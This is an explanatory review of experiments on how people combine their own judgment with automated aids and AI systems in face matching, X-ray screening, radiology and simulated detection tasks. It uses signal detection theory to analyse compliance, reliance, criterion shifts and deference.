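| 92.9% accurate, people didn't know | 52 | 74.3% | 81.2% | 83.6% | 92.9% |
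| 90.5% accurate, errors on easy pairs | 38 | 75.3% | 82.9% | 82.9% | 90.5% |
| 90.5% accurate, errors on hard pairs | 47 | 76.5% | 83.1% | 83.5% | 90.5% |

The coin-flip column is the average of the participants' own accuracy and the system's. A person who copied the system on a random half of the pairs would get this score whether or not the two tended to err on the same pairs. All six groups improved with the system, but they all did worse than the system alone, and none clearly beat the coin-flip score. The control groups hardly changed between the two sets, so the improvement came from the system, not practice.

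With a 97.6% accurate system that only answered "same" or "different", participants made about 14 errors in 84 pairs, while the system made 2. At most 2 of the 14 errors can have come from accepting a wrong answer, so about 12 came from overruling a correct one. Participants also followed some wrong answers, since their accuracy on the pairs the system got wrong fell by 5 points when the faces matched and 15 points when they did not. This caused far fewer errors than overruling did, because the system was rarely wrong.

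The shortfall in d' depends on the ceiling, which the three-step method gives if the operator's and the system's errors are independent. For an unbiased operator with these participants' average d' of 1.67, the ceiling with this system is 3.99, just above the system's own 3.96. The participants reached 2.34. With the 92.9% system and a stated accuracy, they reached 2.28 against a ceiling of 3.08, a shortfall of 0.80. The shortfall in the dot experiment, with a yes-or-no aid of the same reliability, was 0.65.

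These ceilings are rough, because they come from group averages and some of the same pairs were difficult for both people and the network. Human accuracy on a pair correlated with the network's similarity score at 0.56 for matching faces and −0.27 for mismatched ones. The negative sign is expected, since a high similarity score on a mismatched pair means the pair was hard for the network. Correlated errors would lower the ceiling, but not below what the system achieves alone, so at least 0.65 of the 0.80 would remain.

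#### More information about the system

Carragher and Hancock expected that a similarity score might make people worse by encouraging them to overrule the system when the score was near its threshold of 0.50. They found no reliable difference between the groups with and without the score. Each of the system's two errors in a set had a score 0.05 from the threshold, and every correct answer was at least 0.08 from it, so a participant who reversed the answers with scores from 0.45 to 0.55 and copied the rest would have made no errors. Nobody told participants this, and the procedure, as described, gave no feedback from which they could have learned it.

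Telling participants the system's accuracy did not make a reliable difference either. Participants in one experiment knew the exact figure, while those in another were told only that the system would be right on "most" trials. In both experiments, some participants had a system that was right on 54.8% of pairs. Their d' did not change reliably, going from 1.51 to 1.43 when they knew the figure and from 1.57 to 1.48 when they did not. Carragher and Hancock take this as a sign that people can gauge a system's quality for themselves to some degree. But even an ideal user would have gained almost nothing from this system, as with the 60% aid in the dot task.

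#### Errors that people ought to catch

A person can improve on the system only by catching its errors. The fifth experiment tested this by varying which pairs the system got wrong. One version erred on the pairs that people find easiest, which participants in the earlier experiments had matched correctly 89% to 99% of the time, and another erred on the pairs that people find hardest. Each version made 8 errors in 84 pairs.

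Participants scored 0.35 d' below the system that made obvious errors, although Carragher and Hancock had predicted that people would outperform it. The gain did not differ reliably between the two versions of the system. Accuracy on the easy pairs also fell when the system gave the wrong answer, but by less than on the hard pairs.

People gained equally from the two systems, reaching 83% accuracy with each, but they fell further short of the best combination with the system that made obvious mistakes. A person who copied that system but kept their usual answers on the 8 easy pairs it got wrong would have been right more than 99% of the time. They couldn't have known in advance which pairs those were, but their own impression was likely to be strongest on them, and under the contingent criterion model that is when an operator should overrule an aid. With the system that erred on hard pairs,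 a person could have added almost nothing, because people matched those pairs correctly less than half the time.

*Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data from all five experiments and compared performance with the benchmark rules. It used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates each person's d' and the group's at the same time. Performance was closest to the predictions of the least efficient rules, as in the baggage task.

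#### A perfect system and rare impostors

Far fewer than half of travellers use someone else's passport, and experimenters don't choose where real systems make errors. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) addressed both problems by using 160 pairs of faces, of which only 16 were mismatches, and the unaltered answers of a real system, which got every pair right. Participants were told that the system had been over 99.9% accurate on similar tests.

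Participants rated each pair on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same". They then saw the same pair with the system's answer and rated it again. In one experiment, 54 people saw the system's similarity score, and in another, 56 people saw only "match" or "mismatch". The two groups were equally accurate, but the second group shifted towards "match" and was overconfident on difficult pairs.

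No participant reached 100%, although the system was perfect on these pairs and anyone who copied it would have done so. We therefore know the best possible score without a formula or assumptions about independent errors, and the whole shortfall came from disuse of the system. Mueller and colleagues mention later research in which some aided participants achieved perfect scores, but *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that average accuracy was below the system's, both for people who trusted it and for people who did not.

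Unaided performance is harder to interpret when mismatches are rare. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed about 25% of mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when a tenth were. An ideal observer would also miss a larger share of mismatches when they are rare, which accounts for part of the increase.

### A human partner instead of a machine

These results could mean that people combine evidence badly with any partner, or only with machines. McCarley reports that people working with an aid that had a d' of 3 and stated its certainty were substantially less efficient than pairs of people. His abstract gives no figures for the human pairs, so the size of the difference is unclear.

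Some of the difference could come from how efficiency is calculated. If two people are equally sensitive and one of them makes every decision, the pair uses 50% of the available information, measured by the squared ratio that vision researchers use. An operator with a d' of 2 who ignores an aid with a d' of 3 uses only 31%. Human pairs would therefore look more efficient even if no team combined its members' judgments. The gap is smaller if teams settle disagreements by coin flip, which gives 50% for the human pair and 45% for the operator and aid.

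Treating the aid as an equal does not explain the shortfall. Equal weighting is ideal with a peer but not with a better machine, yet it would still give 3.54 in the standard case, or 96% efficiency. People must therefore be doing something worse than adding the aid's reading to their own impression with equal weight.

The human advantage may come from communication. The successful pairs in Bahrami and colleagues' experiments could talk until they agreed, and pairs who could share only their choices did no better than their better member. Two people who say "I'm fairly sure" and "I only got a glimpse" are using a scale they have shared for years, whereas an operator has to learn what an aid's "2.14" means. This difference would also explain why similarity scores didn't help people match faces, but McCarley's comparison doesn't test that explanation.

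### Radiologists and chest X-rays

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of trained professionals with a statistical optimum. (Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the fact-checking experiment described earlier.) The study recruited 227 radiologists through companies that provide remote diagnosis. Using an interface like their usual one, they assessed chest X-rays from past patients and reported the probability that each patient had various conditions.

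The radiologists saw each X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The predictions were probabilities from a neural network trained on about 250,000 X-rays. The history included the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes on why the scan was needed. The network used none of this information.

Radiologists may remember an X-ray they have already seen, so Agarwal and colleagues used three designs. In the first, each radiologist saw each patient only once and worked under the four conditions in random order. In the second, radiologists saw each patient under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. In the third, they gave an unaided assessment before seeing the AI's prediction. The model of how radiologists combined the evidence uses only cases that the same radiologist read both with and without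 AI.

No definitive test exists for most of these conditions, so the researchers compared each assessment with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. A radiologist who correctly disagreed with the specialists would therefore count as wrong. The researchers report that other ways of constructing the reference standard gave similar results.

The AI's predictions were closer to the standard than those of 78% of the radiologists, yet giving radiologists the predictions did not improve their assessments on average. The radiologists' probabilities moved towards the AI's predictions, so they were not ignoring it. Their assessments improved when the AI was very confident and got worse when it was uncertain. They also improved when the radiologist had been uncertain and got worse when the radiologist had been confident. The clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve assessments,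 so radiologists were able to use extra information.

#### A benchmark without bell curves

The benchmark in this experiment is what a perfectly rational reader would conclude from both the radiologist's own assessment and the AI's prediction. It follows the same idea as optimal weighting but does not assume equal bell curves or independent errors. The researchers used the readings made without AI to estimate how likely a condition was for each combination of the radiologist's own probability and the AI's prediction, which the radiologist had not seen. They then compared these estimates with what radiologists reported when they did see the prediction.

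A radiologist who correctly combined their own reading with the AI's would never do worse on average with the AI than without it, because they could ignore the AI. So in the cases where the AI made assessments worse, radiologists combined the evidence incorrectly.

In Agarwal and colleagues' model, this comes from two mistakes. One is automation neglect, another name for disuse. The other is signal dependence neglect, which means treating the AI's prediction as independent of one's own reading when both come from the same X-ray.

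Disuse alone could not produce the result. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the AI's advice always helps people who underweight it but make no other mistake. In the standard case, too, even a quarter of the proper criterion shift helps.

Advice from an aid can make an operator less accurate if the operator ignores the correlation between their errors. Suppose the operator has a d' of 2, the aid has a d' of 1 and reports its evidence, and their errors correlate at 0.5. The formula for correlated errors gives the aid's reading a weight of zero, because the operator's impression already contains everything useful in it. An operator who treats the two as independent will give the aid's reading half the weight of their own impression, and their d' will fall from 2.00 to 1.89 because they count some of the same evidence twice.

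The dot experiments could not have revealed this mistake, because the simulated aid's errors were independent of the operator's. The radiology result suggests that a shortfall measured in the laboratory with an independent aid may understate the problem in a workplace where the person and the software read the same scan.

The researchers also calculated who should diagnose each case, taking into account the cost of radiologists' time. The best choice was usually the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and rarely the radiologist with AI. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, far more cases would go to the radiologist with AI.

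### Reviews of hundreds of experiments

Most experiments on people working with AI do not use detection tasks, and many use tasks with no known optimum. For example, nobody can calculate the best essay that a given writer and chatbot could produce together. Reviewers therefore compare the team with the person or the AI alone, whichever does better.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of over 100 experimental studies. On average, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by a Hedges' g of 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). Hedges' g expresses a difference between averages in standard deviations, usually of scores across people, so it isn't comparable with a difference in d'. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, for example, the aided group's d' was 1.62 below the system's,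 a gap of 1.77 standard deviations of the participants' scores.

The better of operator and aid alone is a low benchmark. In the standard case, a team with a d' of 3.1 would count as a success in a review of this kind, although it would fall short of the ceiling even with a yes-or-no aid. The average loss of 0.23 is therefore measured from a point already below the optimum.

Human-AI combinations did better than either partner alone when the human was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One habit can produce both results in a detection task. The operator from the previous section who always shifts the criterion by 0.6 does better with a 77% accurate aid than either does alone, but worse with a 96% accurate aid than that aid does alone.

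Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes an automated review that repeatedly searches for new studies and adds their results. It covers only generative AI, excluding simple predictive models, rule-based aids and experiments in which the AI was not real, so it includes almost none of the studies in their earlier review. The October 2026 version contains 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers.

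People with AI did better than people alone by a Hedges' g of 0.53. But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. This interval overlaps the one from the 2024 review, so the figures don't show that the loss has grown.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that measured how well the AI did alone. The others can show that AI helped people, but not whether the AI would have done better on its own. The estimate of 0.35 therefore depends on a small subset of experiments that may not be typical.

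A noisy baseline also inflates this benchmark slightly, as it does the best-decides benchmark in the laboratory. This could explain some of the loss, but probably not most of it where the AI is much better than the person.

AI agents did nearly all the work in *AutoAnalysis*, from finding papers to extracting numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had a model from another family check more. They describe their own audits as a sanity check and acknowledge that models from different families may make similar errors. The results also varied greatly between experiments, so an average of −0.35 is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

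### Professionals, students and online participants

The students and paid volunteers in the face and dot experiments may have had little reason to care how well they did. Carragher and Hancock raise this objection and add that people who use a system every day may learn to trust it more. The radiology results partly answer the objection, because the radiologists were professionals doing something close to their normal work for market rates of pay, and they did not appear to use AI any better.

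There is less evidence about baggage screeners. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 certified screeners with 31 students who looked for knives and guns in X-ray images. The screeners were much better, with an average d' of 2.31 against 1.32. A diagnostic aid improved the students' performance but not the screeners', though the difference in the aid's effect between the groups was borderline significant (p = 0.06).

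Chavaillaz and colleagues did not compare either group with an optimum, and the difference doesn't prove that the screeners neglected the aid. An expert has less to gain from the same aid, and an experiment with 30 people may miss a small gain. With a yes-or-no aid whose d' was 1.5, for example, a student who used it perfectly would gain about 0.5 in d', while a screener would gain about 0.3.

Professional screeners also face many false alarms because weapons are rare. An article on airport screeners and explosives detection software in *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter from the security research organisation CASRA, cites several studies in which people complied more when an alarm was more likely to be correct. They adjusted in the right direction, but we can't tell whether they adjusted by the right amount without calculating the optimum.

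For faces, a professional title is a poor guide to ability. Carragher and Hancock cite a 2014 study in which passport officers did no better on average than untrained people, and individual officers' accuracy ranged from 57% to 95%. Mueller and colleagues report similar findings for notaries and supermarket cashiers. Some groups do better, including German passport officers in one study and, more consistently, specialist facial examiners and people with exceptional face recognition ability. These specialists could gain the most from working with software, because their ability is closest to the software's.

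Carragher and Hancock describe a 2015 study in which experience with a system did not prevent errors. Software searched a database of millions of photographs and returned the eight faces most similar to a target. Students made errors on more than half the trials, and so did professional passport reviewers who used such software daily at work. Choosing from eight candidates is harder than judging one pair, and the study did not calculate an optimum, so it doesn't show how many of the errors were avoidable.

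In *AutoAnalysis*, however, crowdworkers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants did. Experiments like Carragher and Hancock's may therefore overstate how much accuracy a trained workforce with something at stake would lose. But Vaccaro and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory, because studies of crowdworkers may also differ in their tasks and AI systems. There is no sign in Carragher and Hancock's data that skill at the task helps. In their first experiment, people who matched faces well alone gained about as much from the system as people who matched them badly (r = −0.11). The system was far better than almost everyone, so ideal users would all have ended up near its level, and the worst matchers would have gained much more than the best.

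## Splitting the shortfall into compliance and reliance

When people matched faces with the help of a good recognition system, most of their avoidable errors came from overruling it when it was right. A single d' for the team can't show where such a shortfall comes from. Operators might ignore the aid's alarms, keep looking after the aid has found nothing, or do both, and a designer would want to treat these habits differently. Researchers therefore estimate the operator's criterion twice, once for the trials on which the aid answered "signal" and once for the rest, and compare each estimate with the best criterion for that answer.

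### Estimating two criteria for one operator

Suppose the operator in the standard case does 1,000 trials with the yes-or-no aid. The aid answers "signal" on about 500 of them, of which 467 contain a signal and 33 do not. The operator also answers "signal" on 438 of the 467 and on 11 of the 33. The hit rate is therefore 0.94 and the false alarm rate 0.33, which gives a criterion of −0.55 by the usual formula. The best criterion after the aid answers "signal" is −1.32, so the operator has shifted the criterion in the right direction, but less than half as far as would be best. The criterion on these trials measures compliance. The same calculation on the other 500 trials, where the best criterion is +1.32, measures reliance.

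These estimates are poor when the aid is good and the session is of ordinary length. In 100 aided trials the standard aid gives only three or four false alarms, so the operator's false alarm rate after "signal" depends on that many responses. The correction of adding 0.5 to every count also has more effect on such small numbers, and would make an ideal operator appear to have criteria of about ±1.2.

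One remedy is to assume that the operator sees as well with the aid as without it. The criterion then follows from the hit rate alone, which rests on about 47 trials instead of three. Rearranging a formula in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives

c = d'/2 − z(hit rate)

which for a hit rate of 0.938 is 1 − 1.54 = −0.54. Bartlett and McCarley made this assumption when they fitted the contingent criterion model to the data from their three experiments. If it is wrong, the estimate is wrong too. An operator who looked less carefully when the aid was present, so that their d' fell to 1.5, would produce the same hit rate with a criterion of −0.79, and the investigator would underestimate their compliance.

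### The criteria of the 2017 participants

The fitted criteria averaged −0.54 after "signal" (95% interval −0.70 to −0.39) and +0.60 after "no signal" (0.45 to 0.76). The best criteria were −1.19 and +1.19, which are closer to zero than in the standard case because the participants' average d' was a little above 2. Participants moved their criteria 45% of the way from zero to the best value after "signal" and 50% of the way after "no signal".

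It isn't clear from these figures which of the aid's two answers participants used better. Compliance was 0.65 from its optimum and reliance was 0.59 from its own. But participants' criterion without the aid was already slightly conservative, at about +0.08, and the aid's "signal" answers shifted it from there by 0.62, while its "no signal" answers shifted it by only 0.52. Both differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, so the safest reading is that participants underused both answers to about the same degree.

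Bartlett and McCarley also calculated the gaps directly from participants' responses, without the fitted model.

| Distance from the best criterion | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After "signal" | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| After "no signal" | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

Earning points in the third experiment did not bring participants' criteria closer to the optimum. The pooled gaps are a little larger than the fitted ones, probably in part because of averaging. With the standard aid, the best criteria for two people with a d' of 1 and 3 average ±1.76, while the best criteria for one person with a d' of 2 are ±1.32.

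Bartlett and McCarley cite three earlier studies in which operators also moved their criterion toward the aid's answer, but by less than they should have. Elvers and Elrif tested alarms, Meyer tested warnings on a simulated production line, and Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied systems that help soldiers tell friends from enemies.

People do the same without any aid. When signals become more common or misses more costly, observers in detection experiments adjust their criterion too little. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, describe this "sluggish beta" as a robust phenomenon, where "beta" is the criterion expressed as odds. An aid's answer affects an ideal observer in the same way as a change in the base rate, since "signal" from the standard aid raises the probability of a signal from 50% to 93%. Disuse of an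 aid may therefore come less from distrust of machines than from a general reluctance to let probabilities override what one sees.

This reluctance can lead to too much compliance as well as too little, as with the operator who makes the same shift for every aid. Students in Meyer's experiment found it especially hard to ignore warnings that carried no information.

### What it costs to overrule good advice

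The next table applies the fitted criteria to 1,000 trials of the standard case, with the results rounded to whole numbers.

| | Copies the aid | Best criteria | 2017 criteria | Ignores the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the aid | 100% | 97% | 90% | 80% |
| Correct answers overruled | 0 | 10 | 54 | 148 |
| Wrong answers overruled | 0 | 25 | 45 | 56 |
| Total errors | 67 | 51 | 77 | 159 |

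The operator with the 2017 criteria catches 67% of the aid's errors, and the best operator catches 38%. The operator with the 2017 criteria still makes more errors overall, 7.7% against 5.1%, because they also overrule 6% of the aid's correct answers instead of 1%. The aid is right 14 times as often as it is wrong, so the extra errors from overruling correct answers outnumber the extra aid errors caught.

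Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, set out the bookkeeping behind this result. Each time, a person either follows or overrides advice that is either right or wrong, and the final decision is correct if they follow right advice or override wrong advice. It follows that

final accuracy = aid's accuracy + correct overrides − wrong overrides

when all three are percentages of the trials. A person therefore improves on the aid only if more than half of their overrides are correct. The best operator overrules the aid on about 35 trials in 1,000 and is right on 72% of them. The operator with the 2017 criteria does so on 99 trials and is right on 45%, slightly less often than someone tossing a coin.

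The figure of 45% includes some good decisions. If the aid answers "signal" and the image looks strongly like noise, overruling the aid is sensible. Overruling it does harm in the cases near the operator's criterion. An impression of −0.54 gives odds of about three to one in favour of noise, but the aid's answer gives odds of 14 to one in favour of a signal. Together they make a signal nearly five times as likely as noise, so an operator who overrules the aid on such an impression will be right about 17% of the time.

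The extra errors can be divided between the aid's two answers. After "signal", the operator's criterion of −0.54 adds 14 errors per 1,000 trials compared with the best criterion. After "no signal", the criterion of +0.60 adds 11. Together they account for the whole increase from 51 errors with the best criteria to 77, with about 55% due to poor compliance and 45% to poor reliance. The same division doesn't work in units of d'. The team's d' is 2.86 and the best possible is 3.27, a loss of 0.41. Correcting either criterion alone recovers about 0.3, so the two parts add up to more than the whole loss.

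A team with these criteria would be right on 92.3% of trials, but the 2017 participants were right on only about 90%. Differences between participants could explain the gap. If half of them ignored the aid and the other half shifted their criteria by 1.14, the average shift would be 0.57, as in the fitted model. But the first half would be right on 84% of trials and the second half on 95%, averaging 89.5%, because ignoring the aid would lose far more accuracy than the larger shift would gain.

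Bartlett and McCarley describe their participants as "unanimously too conservative in their automation dependence". Their evidence is that the intervals around the gaps exclude zero, but those intervals are for the group's average. They show that participants shifted too little on average, which could be true even if some of them used the aid almost perfectly.

### What agreement rates leave out

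Operators can reach the same rate of agreement with the aid in different ways, so the agreement rate can't replace the criteria, although it is easier to record. In the standard case, someone who follows the coin-flip rule, copying the aid on a random half of the trials and ignoring it on the rest, agrees with the aid 90% of the time, the same as the operator with the 2017 criteria.

| | Shifts the criterion (−0.54 and +0.60) | Copies the aid on half the trials |
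|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the aid | 90% | 90% |
| Correct answers overruled | 6% | 8% |
| Wrong answers overruled | 67% | 42% |
| Total errors | 7.7% | 11.3% |

Schoeffer and colleagues point out that how much people follow advice is separate from how well they choose when to follow it. If an aid is right 93% of the time, a person who agrees with it on 90% of trials could be right on as few as 83% of trials, if they overrule only correct answers, or as many as 97%, if they catch every error.

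Sorting the trials by the aid's answer doesn't settle the matter either. After "signal", the person who copies the aid on half the trials would have a hit rate of 0.92 and a false alarm rate of 0.58, which give a criterion of −0.81. After "no signal", the criterion would be +0.81. An investigator would conclude that this person shifts their criterion by 0.81 in response to the aid, although they never shift it. Bartlett and McCarley point out that any strategy that makes operators tend to agree with the aid will produce different criteria after its two answers.

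The values of −0.54 and +0.60 therefore describe how participants' responses depended on the aid's answer, regardless of the mental process behind them. The sum of errors in the first table is calculated for an operator who shifts the criterion, and its split between overruled correct answers and caught errors would change if participants did something else. Tikhomirov and colleagues set out to test whether operators use this criterion shift, which is sometimes called a "sluggish contingent cutoff".

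### Aids that cry wolf and aids that miss

The aid in the 2017 experiments produced false alarms and misses equally often. A designer can trade one for the other by moving the aid's cutoff. Many people suspect that false alarms do more harm than misses, because operators who hear too many of them start to ignore the aid's alarms.

An ideal operator would respond separately to an aid's false alarms and its misses. Botzer and colleagues explain that the best response to an alarm depends on the aid's positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are correct, while the best response to silence depends on its negative predictive value, the share of its silences that are correct. The ideal operator would therefore rely completely on the silences of an aid that never misses, no matter how many false alarms it gives, and comply completely with the alarms of an aid that never gives a false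 one, no matter how much it misses.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. Their 32 students at the University of Illinois used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and had to press a key if the gauge left its safe range. A quarter of the students had no aid. The others had a computer voice that spoke when it detected a failure, and the voice was either perfect or right on 60% of trials. One of the 60% aids made only false alarms and the other only misses. The students knew which kind of error to expect, and a flash at the end of each 30-second trial showed whether their response had been correct.

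| | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Correct silences | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| Misses | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Reported a failure after a correct alarm | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Reported a failure after a false alarm | – | 35% | – |
| Reported a failure after a correct silence | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Reported a failure after a miss | – | – | 95% |
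| d' (3.03 with no aid) | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time (0.82 s with no aid) | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |

The two unreliable aids are mirror images, and an operator with the unaided group's d' of 3.03 could have reached about 3.15 with either one. But students with the false-alarm-prone aid had a d' about one unit lower than students with no aid, and also lower than students with the miss-prone aid. They were slow to respond even when the alarm was correct, taking 1.69 seconds, compared with 0.91 seconds for unaided students on the same trials and 0.37 seconds for students whose aid gave no false alarms.

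Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. Their evidence about reliance comes from steering error, measured in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid steered worse than those with the perfect aid, even on trials where the voice stayed silent. This aid never missed a failure, so the students had no need to check the gauge until the voice spoke, but they seem to have been watching it anyway.

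There may have been a good reason for this. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded on 72 of 80 trials, and the student had to read the gauge each time because only 56% of the alarms were correct. Someone who expects an alarm on nine trials out of ten might sensibly look at the gauge in advance. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation, because students who had looked in advance should have responded faster after the alarm, and these students responded more slowly. They suggest instead that the frequent voice may have distracted students from steering, or that false alarms may have lowered their trust in the aid as a whole, because a false alarm is obvious at once while a miss may go unnoticed until the trial ends.

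Students accepted a false alarm 35% of the time but a miss only 5% of the time, though this doesn't seem to reflect greater trust in alarms than in silences. Both groups were too ready to report a failure, by a similar amount. Each group's average hit and false alarm rates give a criterion of −0.55 after an alarm from the false-alarm-prone aid, where the best was about −0.1, and −0.37 after silence from the miss-prone aid, where the best was about +0.1. But their sensitivity differed, at about 1.9 after the unreliable alarms and 2.6 after the unreliable silences. By this measure, students complied slightly too much with alarms that were often false, and the extra harm came from reading the gauge less accurately. These are rough figures from groups of seven or eight students, but they show why slow responses and low accuracy aren't enough to prove that operators gave an alarm too little weight.

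The students also underused the perfect aid. They overruled 4% of its alarms and 7% of its silences, making about four errors in 80 trials when copying the aid would have produced none.

Later evidence on whether false alarms are worse is less clear. In *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation whose response bias matches their own*, Bartlett and McCarley (2018) used a simulated baggage screening task with an aid prone to either false alarms or misses. They also tested whether operators prefer an aid that has the same bias as they do, which might explain the earlier results. A points system encouraged some participants to report targets readily, others to report them cautiously and others to be neutral.

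Accuracy and response times did not show that false alarms were generally more harmful than misses, regardless of the participants' own bias. The only difference was that people reported targets faster with the miss-prone aid, which is reasonable because alarms from an aid that rarely raises false ones need less checking. Bartlett concludes in her thesis that the greater harm from false alarms may be a less robust effect than earlier studies suggested.

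The reliability of the aids may explain much of the disagreement, since the baggage aid was right 95% of the time and the unreliable gauge aids only 60%. If half the bags contained a target and all of the baggage aid's errors were false alarms, 91% of its alarms would still have been correct, compared with 56% in the gauge experiment. Participants would have had little reason to doubt the alarms, and few false alarms would have annoyed them. Where signals are rare, most of even an accurate aid's alarms are false. Alarms in such jobs are about as trustworthy as those in the gauge experiment, so the baggage result is not strong evidence that false alarms would do no extra harm there.

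## Working out how operators combine the aid's answer with their own

Bartlett and McCarley fitted criteria of −0.54 and +0.60 to their participants. These values could come from a real criterion shift or from copying the aid on some trials and ignoring it on others. The difference matters to designers because an operator who copies the aid at random will sometimes accept its obvious mistakes, which an operator who shifts a criterion would usually catch.

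### Shifting the criterion or deferring

Under a sluggish criterion shift, operators use their own impression on every trial and move their criterion in the right direction, but not far enough. They overrule the aid mainly on the images they are most confident about.

Under discrete deference, operators adopt the aid's answer on some trials and ignore it on the others, and they are as likely to ignore it when they are barely convinced of their own answer as when they are certain. The coin-flip and probability-matching rules are two versions of this strategy with fixed rates of deference.

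Suppose the aid wrongly answers "signal" on three noise images, which give the standard operator impressions of −0.3, −0.8 and −2.5. With a criterion of −0.54, the operator accepts the aid's answer on the first image and overrules it on the other two. An operator who defers on half the trials has a 50% chance of overruling the aid on each image. This operator is therefore as likely to accept the aid's wrong answer on the third image as on the first, even though the third impression gives odds of about 150 to one in favour of noise.

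### The 2017 comparison

A rule can match people's d' without matching their criteria, as probability matching did, so Bartlett and McCarley fitted four models to the hits and false alarms of all 108 participants. The models used only the aid's yes-or-no answers, because participants seemed to ignore the graded readings. The researchers compared the models using the deviance information criterion (DIC), a score that is lower for models that fit the data better and higher for models that are more complicated. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 3 to 7 is considerable evidence for the model with the lower DIC.

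| Model | DIC |
|---|---|
| Discrete deference, with rates spread evenly over people | 2374 |
| Contingent criterion | 2375 |
| Discrete deference, with the spread estimated from the data | 2377 |
| Best-decides | 2652 |
| "No" only if both say no | 4120 |

The comparison rules out the last two models but can't distinguish between the others. The deference model at first estimated the typical rate of deference and how tightly people clustered around it. The typical rate was 0.50, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.96, and people did not cluster around it but were spread evenly from almost never deferring to almost always deferring. Fixing the spread as even left the model with one less quantity to estimate and improved its score from 2377 to 2374.

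Bartlett and McCarley still leaned towards the criterion shift. They thought it unlikely that people would share no tendency in how much they defer to the aid, whereas the criterion model implied that people consistently shift too little. Their result also matched earlier studies of aided detection, and the way people under-adjust their criterion when they have no aid.

The argument from consistency is the weaker of the two, because the intervals around the fitted criteria apply only to the group's average. Individuals can differ greatly in how far they follow an aid. In the face-matching study *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, 8 of 160 people accepted every answer from a system that was right on 38 of 40 pairs. Another participant scored only 60%, and so must have overruled at least 14 of the system's correct answers. This range makes evenly scattered deference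 rates less surprising.

A rough check with the standard case suggests that neither account alone is quite right. An operator with the fitted criteria would fall 0.41 d' below the best use of the yes-or-no aid. A group whose deference rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1 would average a d' of about 2.45, or 0.82 below the best use. The participants fell 0.69 below it, between the two predictions. This could be because operators combine shifting their criteria with deferring to the aid, or because the size of the shift differs greatly between people.

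### A mixture of both

Tikhomirov and colleagues tested that possibility in two experiments. Instead of coloured dots, participants saw numerical readings that tended to differ between signal and noise, and judged which state had produced them. The researchers changed the average readings for one group of participants to make the task harder. (The 2022 preprint by Tikhomirov and colleagues describes the change as one in the readings' standard deviation. Either change makes the two curves overlap more.)

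Tikhomirov and colleagues fitted the contingent criterion model, the discrete deference model and a mixture in which a participant chooses at random between the two strategies on every trial. The mixture fitted best. They conclude that operators are inefficient in more than one way, since they shift their criterion too little on some trials and defer to the aid without regard to their own evidence on others.

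The mixture model contains both simpler models as special cases, so before any penalty for complexity it always fits at least as well as either of them. It could also fit well even if operators used only one strategy. If an operator's criterion shift varied from trial to trial, so that they sometimes almost ignored the aid and sometimes followed it regardless of what they saw, their responses would look much like a mixture of two strategies.

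Research on advice gives the mixture some independent support. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed studies in which people made a numerical estimate, saw someone else's and could then revise their own. In each study the revisions formed three clusters, because people kept their own estimate, adopted the advice or settled somewhere between. In his model, people first decide quickly whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and those who compromise then average the estimates, which takes more effort. Detection might not produce the same clusters, because yes-or-no answers are harder to average than estimates. Still, a person who sometimes compromises and sometimes just adopts the advice is close to the operator in Tikhomirov and colleagues' model.

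### Trials that would separate the strategies

Bartlett and McCarley suggested varying the strength of the signal. The table shows why this should work. It is for cases where the aid's answer is wrong and images of three difficulty levels appear in random order, so operators can't adjust their criteria to the difficulty in advance.

| Operator's d' on the image | Shifts the criterion by 0.57 | Defers on half the trials | Chooses evenly between the two |
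|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hard) | Overrules 47% of wrong answers | 35% | 41% |
| 3 (easy) | 82% | 47% | 65% |
| 5 (obvious) | 97% | 50% | 74% |

Operators who shift their criterion catch nearly all of the aid's obvious mistakes, while those who defer to the aid on half the trials catch at most half on average, however obvious the mistakes are. Ten easy images with wrong advice would be enough to tell the two kinds of operator apart, because one who defers on half the trials would overrule the aid on nine or more of them only about 1% of the time.

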